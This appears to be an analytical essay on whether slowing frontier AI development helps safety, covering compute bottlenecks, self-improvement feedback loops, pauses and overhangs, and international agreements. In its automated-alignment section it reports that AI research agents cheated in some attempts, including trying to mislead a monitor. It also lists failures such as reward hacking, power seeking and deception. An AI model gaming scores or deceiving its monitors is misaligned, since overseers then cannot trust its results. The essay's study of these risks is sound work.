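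Some evidence suggests that experiment compute is a tighter bottleneck. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research from the University of Chicago's XLab in which the improvements that helped most at large scale also took the most compute to find and validate. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiment compute to limit progress, but thought AI could get significantly more out of each experiment.

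Company budgets offer a separate check on the survey figure in the AI Futures Model, in which ten times the experiment compute gives 2.5 times the research effort. Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries in 2024. If OpenAI divided its budget efficiently, compute's 59 percent share of this spending equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, so ten times the compute gives 3.9 times the effort. One critic guessed that doubling Anthropic's chips would raise its research output only 1.18x, which implies 1.7x for a tenfold increase. The survey figure lies between these two estimates. With $\beta$ at 1, the slowdown from a tenfold cut in research compute would be between 4.2x and 6.2x across this range, compared with the earlier estimate of 5x.

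Experiments would give better evidence. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. This would avoid inferring the elasticity from prices that changed at the same time as other factors.

### How feedback loops combine

The effect of a slowdown depends both on how well labour replaces compute and on how AI changes the amount of research labour available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies this feedback in a series of models. Whitfill and Wu are among its nine authors.

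The simplest model includes researchers and the software they have already developed, but no compute. In the second, training compute and software efficiency together determine AI capability, and more capable AI helps with research. The third adds experiment compute, inference compute for AI researchers, and data, any of which can become a bottleneck. In the last of the main models, AI also raises economic output or a company's revenue, which pays for more compute and data, so compute is no longer a fixed input.

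In the main feedback loop, greater software efficiency raises capability, which feeds back into research. Suppose a 10 percent gain in software efficiency raises capability by 5 percent (an elasticity of 0.5), and a 10 percent gain in capability raises research output by 6 percent (an elasticity of 0.6). A 10 percent gain in software efficiency then raises research output by about 3 percent, because the combined elasticity is the product of the two, 0.3. If either elasticity falls to zero, gains in software efficiency no longer raise research output through this loop, however large the other elasticity is.

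Existing software also affects research directly, usually by leaving only harder ideas to find. Write $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ for the elasticity of capability with respect to software efficiency and $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ for the elasticity of research output with respect to capability. Software progress accelerates with no additional people or chips if

$$(1-\beta) + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

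which is the same as saying that the product must exceed $\beta$. In the example, 0.3 would be enough only if ideas got harder to find quite slowly. The condition has the same form as the one for a taste-only singularity in the AI Futures Model.

The elasticities capture bottlenecks. If experiment compute is scarce, more capable AI adds less to research, so $\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}$ falls. AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training has two stages that each take half the compute, and AI makes the second stage ten times more efficient. Total compute falls by 45 percent, but even eliminating the second stage's compute would reduce the total by only half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

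### Are the loops strong enough?

To test the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x a year, so keeping software progress at that pace has required research effort to triple every year. They also estimate that tripling effective compute adds about 7 points to the index. AI can therefore sustain the pace by itself only if each 7-point gain triples research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point in logarithmic terms.

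The actual figure appears to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Even if the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff have since reported is right, it comes to only 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold increase in research effort over the same 16 points.

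A second method also gives a low figure. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a factor for how much their work improves as models get better. Cunningham and colleagues put that factor at 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 study. Even at 0.3, the figure would reach the threshold only if running AI researchers took more than half of all research spending. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the actual share but think it is probably still low.

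The threshold is uncertain. If software efficiency grows 10x a year, as one estimate in the paper suggests, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent figure. But 10x is hard to reconcile with the index. Combined with the usual 4x to 5x annual growth in training compute, it should add about 25 points a year, whereas Claude took more than a year to gain 16.

There are signs that the loop is getting stronger. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of the AI research cases that Anthropic compared, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, though some of that growth reflects a starting share that must have been 1 percent or less. The growth also means that research effort may now be increasing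 faster than 3x a year. If software progress hasn't sped up to match, the return to research is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assume.

AI researchers may also run out of easy improvements. In a 2026 experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' budget covered both inference and experiments, so it is unclear which was the bottleneck. Their curve also came from a single run.

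In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The evidence that the loop falls short today is reasonable, though it rests mainly on staff estimates of their own productivity, and it is much weaker evidence about next year. To improve the evidence, the paper recommends that companies publish their spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers, and ask managers how much faster progress would be with twice the people, twice the compute, or both.

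### Which slowdowns work better

The table below shows how the elasticity changes the effects of three restrictions on a company whose research labour stays the same. As in the first table, labour and experiments have equal weight. The second row uses the earlier method for a tenfold cut, with $\beta$ at 1.

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort left if experiments stop | None | None | 32 percent |
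| Slowdown from a tenfold cut in training and experiments | 7.4x | 5.6x | 4.7x |
| Research speed after a pause, with four times the experiment compute | 1.6x | 2.0x | 2.3x |

A compute freeze is most effective when labour is a poor substitute for experiments. If AI increases research labour tenfold during the freeze, research effort rises only 1.8x at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, but 4.6x at 2.58. A freeze also stops companies from using AI revenue to expand their compute, but it doesn't stop the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. If that loop has already crossed the threshold, the freeze won't stop the acceleration. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates progress on a constant stock of chips after AI has automated AI research, and concludes that a year of progress could easily be more than three times as fast as before.

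The effect of the tenfold research cut depends less on the elasticity, because much of the slowdown comes from having less training compute. Once AI does nearly all the research, the elasticity may hardly matter. A tenfold cut then removes nine tenths of both the AI researchers and the experiments, so research effort falls tenfold whatever the elasticity, or by less if large numbers of AI researchers duplicate each other's work.

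A reallocation is different because its rules may treat experiments and AI researchers separately. If the two are good substitutes, a company could respond to a limit on experiments by running more AI researchers, so the limit has to cover both. If they are poor substitutes, limiting experiments alone is enough to hold back research.

A pause stops research regardless of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, but research restarts faster when the two are good substitutes, because the company can use its extra chips without waiting for more researchers.

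Whether experiments must scale with frontier training runs matters even more if a limit applies only to training. Suppose a company splits its research compute equally between training and experiments, then must halve its training compute and moves the freed chips to experiments. The ratio of experiment compute to training compute triples, so the company can run three times as many near-frontier experiments. It would have less compute to train models with better methods but might find those methods faster.

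An equal tenfold cut leaves that ratio unchanged. If smaller training runs need only smaller experiments, research effort doesn't fall and the cut slows progress 3.2x. If researchers still have to test methods at the scale of the best existing models, and extra labour can't replace those tests, research effort falls tenfold and so does the pace of progress.

Past data can't show which is right, because companies developed their methods while training runs were growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that software progress has mostly favoured large training runs, which suggests that capability could stagnate if compute stopped growing. But they also suggest that companies may have had little reason to look for methods that work at small scale, and a long slowdown would give them that reason.

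## Whether safety research advances while the frontier waits

Moving chips to safety research makes AI safer only if safety researchers were short of chips. They may instead lack people, time, or models advanced enough to show the failures that matter most. If people are scarce, extra compute helps only to the extent that AI can do their work. If time is scarce, any delay helps, even one that frees no compute. But if researchers need stronger models, a pause delays safety research as well as capability progress.

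### Is there enough to learn from today's models?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He does not ask them to stop training. His main reason, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies use the time for alignment.

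Amodei thinks the pause that others proposed in 2023 would have come too early, because the models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents or deceive anyone. According to Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026), Amodei compares studying those models' alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. But if the models of 2023 taught researchers so little about those of 2026, today's models may teach them little about those of 2028, which counts against a pause now as well. The best reply is probably that deception and unrequested cyberattacks have now appeared, so researchers can at least study the right kinds of failure.

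How much time safety researchers need is also in dispute, and neither side can cite a measurement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risks depends on choices such as how carefully developers train their models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research.

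Some safety research also makes models more capable. During a pause, a company could collect these improvements and use them all when capability research resumed. Nobody appears to have measured this spillover, and Gan leaves it out of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, his study of how pauses and limits affect risk.

### Can AI do the research?

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised the question of whether models could speed up alignment research as they already speed up AI development. The company released a larger study in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten failures, one at a time:

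| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request hidden in an adversarial prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
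| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up. After a monitor approved the code, the agent spent about 30 minutes training a small open model on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

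Each method was scored by the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that it closed. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero overall if even one of them did not improve. Agents couldn't train the model on answers from Claude or any larger model, and Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

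Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. For all ten failures, the best method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues tried on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, still worked.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents human ideas to start from made no difference. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and each winning automated method was the best of about 150, so luck inflated its score.

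Five agents cost $960 over 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, so a single human idea could cost $1,200. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes only 75 chip-hours, which suggests that chips don't limit this kind of research. Chen and colleagues name human researchers' time as the bottleneck, and their agents remove much of that bottleneck.

Compute and time would matter more for failures that appear only after a model has worked for days. If each test took three days, five agents would need 90 days for 150 attempts, compared with 15 hours if each took half an hour. With enough chips, a company could run all 150 at once, but then no attempt could build on another. Building on earlier attempts seems to help. Stopping the agents from reading each other's results lowered their score on sycophancy from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, though in only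 one run of each kind. Chen and colleagues worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. A slower frontier would help by giving safety researchers more time for long tests, even if they received no extra chips.

### What the agents can't yet show

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 without most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

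This is encouraging for a company that wants its existing models to help align their successors. But an agent can work on a successor only once it is at least partly trained. In a complete pause, agents could work only on models the company had already trained. A slowdown that let the company train a stronger model and then hold back its release would give safety researchers more to study, but it would also create the riskier model sooner.

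The results apply only to failures that people already know how to measure. A failure that is rare today, or too minor to have a benchmark, might become dangerous in a stronger model. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score, but some tried to mislead the monitor. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating.

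Undetected mistakes may be a bigger problem than cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes important but vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. Agents and people could overlook the same errors and wrongly conclude that the next model is safe. More compute could make this worse, because agents would produce more research than people could examine. The August study is therefore good evidence that compute and capable models can replace people in safety work with clear tests, but only weak evidence about other safety work.

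### What happens when a pause ends

The usual objection to a pause, slowdown (d), is the overhang of chips that builds up while researchers wait.

In one simple view, progress resumes at its old rate after a 12-month pause, so every later milestone arrives 12 months late. In another, progress catches up with where it would have been, so the pause eventually delays nothing, and the company passes through the later levels of capability much faster.

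Gan's equations give a result between these extremes. As in his other models, development takes 18 months at full speed, and research capacity doubles every 12 months. If a company pauses for the first 12 months and then gives research its usual share, the finishing time $T$, in months, satisfies

$$2^{T/12} = 2^{18/12} + 1 \approx 3.83$$

The 1 represents the research capacity the company missed while it waited. With a 12-month pause, development ends after 23.2 months, only 5.2 months later than without one. The company crosses the upper half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. If the pause starts in month 10 instead, completion comes 8.5 months late, because less development remains in which to catch up.

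In practice, a company that has skipped a year of training runs might catch up less than this, because its engineers learn how to do each run from the ones before it.

The overhang can lower the risk in Gan's model. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The early AI model isn't very dangerous, so waiting adds little risk, and the company later spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the company is then waiting with an AI model that is already dangerous.

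A regulator shouldn't rely on this result, because it assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger model doesn't depend on how fast the company does it. A hurried company has less time to test each model. Gan acknowledges that faster catch-up could add risk if the assumption fails.

### Repeating the original path

A company doesn't have to use its extra chips to catch up. It could instead give capability research exactly the compute it would have had without the pause. In Gan's equations, research speed depends only on that compute and on the company's own models, so progress would repeat its original path, just later. Gan calls this the replay identity. After a wait of $\tau$ months, the share of compute that capability research needs is

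$$\frac{1}{2}\times 2^{-\tau/6}$$

After 12 months this is one eighth, or 12.5 percent, instead of one half:

| Months into the path | On time: total compute | On time: capability research | A year late: total compute | A year late: capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 400 | 50 |
| 6 | 200 | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| 12 | 400 | 200 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 18 | 800 | 400 | 3,200 | 400 |

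The late company has four times as much total compute at every stage but uses the same amount for capability research, so it has 87.5 percent of its compute left for safety research and customers, compared with 50 percent on the original schedule. An aggregate model would not show this difference because it tracks only total compute.

The saving comes entirely from compute growth. If investors responded to the pause by funding only a doubling of compute that year, the replay would need a quarter of the company's compute. If compute didn't grow at all, it would need half. The company must also obey the limit. On the day it restarts, it could put 400 units into capability research instead of 50, making that research 2.8 times as fast.

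### Learn first, then replay

Gan uses the replay identity to design a policy for a regulator who has promised to keep the whole industry's monthly risk of catastrophe at or below about 5 percent and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months.

For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research. It then replays the original path, with 12.5 percent of compute for capability and the rest for safety. The modelled probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 8 percent figure assumes that safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in Gan's baseline, and at baseline productivity it falls to 2 percent.

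Below some level of productivity, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy. With no safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, even if the company had stopped advancing, so safety research must halve the risk 5.8 times. At baseline productivity, with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, so productivity must be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, of the baseline.

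Gan's policy needs 0.69, because it also has to spend compute on capability and offset the danger of each step to a stronger model. This means safety researchers with their usual 5 percent of compute would have to halve the risk about every 12 months. The baseline pace is every eight months, and the absolute minimum pace is about every 14.

Nobody knows whether real safety research meets this standard, since the baseline comes from the AI Futures Project's guesses. If safety research achieved nothing, some slowdowns would be harmful. The Project's compute floors, for example, would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level without learning how to make it safer.

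The policy is also hard to finance. Customers receive nothing for 30 months, while total compute grows 32-fold. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the services customers would have received over five years, but it is that small only because full service resumes after the 30 months. A company with no revenue from customers could hardly pay for the growth in compute, and without that growth the replay would need a larger share of the total.

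A milder version looks more practical. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the baseline, the company can learn for 7.5 months and then give 21 percent of compute to capability, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. The modelled risk at baseline productivity is again 8 percent. Customers lose 4.1 percent of their services over five years, but they still lose about half of the first two years' services.

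### Would it be better to wait for stronger models?

Gan also tests the view that safety researchers should wait for better models to study. He considers a 12-month pause during which capability compute goes to safety research, followed by a replay. In some versions, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development, or half of early safety knowledge stops being useful.

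| Productivity at the end, relative to the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once | Fall in risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 100 percent | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| 3x | 100 percent | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| 1x | 50 percent | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| 3x | 50 percent | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

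Waiting helps noticeably only when both changes apply, and then by only about 3 points. What researchers learn early protects against all later models, which makes up for most of what they miss by studying weaker ones.

The table doesn't cover the most pessimistic case. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that the productivity of safety research can rise by much more than a factor of three within a few years. If that happens again, an early pause would achieve far less. But a late pause is difficult too, because the company must hold a dangerous model while it learns. With the usual amount of safety research and no further growth in compute, a month's delay adds risk from month 15.9 onward, shortly after the company passes the middle of the capability range.

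### How a pause could backfire

A different kind of model supports the fear of an overhang. It adds up the contributions of compute and software efficiency to capability, measured in factors of ten. Explosive growth begins when the total reaches a fixed level, because AI can then do most research. After that, software drives progress, since AI systems can improve it without waiting for new factories.

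Suppose growth becomes explosive once a company's combined gains from compute and software reach ten orders of magnitude above today's level, and 12 orders of magnitude of software improvement are still to be found. Without a pause, the company gets six from compute and four from software, which leaves eight orders of magnitude of software improvement when growth becomes explosive. During a pause, it keeps adding chips but stops looking for better methods, so it eventually reaches the same point with seven from compute and three from software, which leaves nine.

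If AI researchers find a fixed fraction of the remaining improvements each year, progress is 9/8 as fast as it would have been. The company also has more of these researchers, because in this model a training run ten times larger leaves it with enough chips to run about 3.2 times as many copies of the finished AI. Research speed rises with the square root of the number of copies, so the extra copies make research 1.8 times as fast. Together, the two effects double the peak speed of progress.

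These numbers are illustrative, and the model doesn't include safety research, so it can't show whether the pause was worthwhile. It does show that a compute freeze can leave fewer software improvements to speed up progress later than a pause that stops software research, because researchers keep improving software during the freeze. After such a pause, those improvements are still to be made, and they speed up progress during the most dangerous period.

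The model also assumes that nothing limits the company after it restarts. In Gan's replay, capability research gets no more compute than it would have had originally, so the company can't use its extra chips to run more AI researchers on capability. Whether a pause backfires therefore depends largely on whether capability research is still limited afterwards.

### Rivals

Rivals make such a limit harder to keep. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing for a commercial prize. In the model, they finish development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under the common rule that would serve their joint interests. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow only partway, so risk falls much less.

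Competition between countries limits how long a pause can last. In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a country that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because at first it gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's ideas. That is just long enough for the learning phase of Gan's policy, but far shorter than the many years Lifland wants. Lifland therefore thinks the US would probably need an international agreement.

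The compute growth that makes a replay easier also makes an agreement to pause harder to sustain. After both countries have paused for two years, the follower could secretly restart and catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, leaving the leader less time to respond. Under Gan's illustrative monitoring costs, both countries have reason to cooperate for only 18.9 months, or 25.5 months if they also verify each other's safety research. Halving the monitoring costs extends cooperation to 31.8 months, about half of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan for the US and China.
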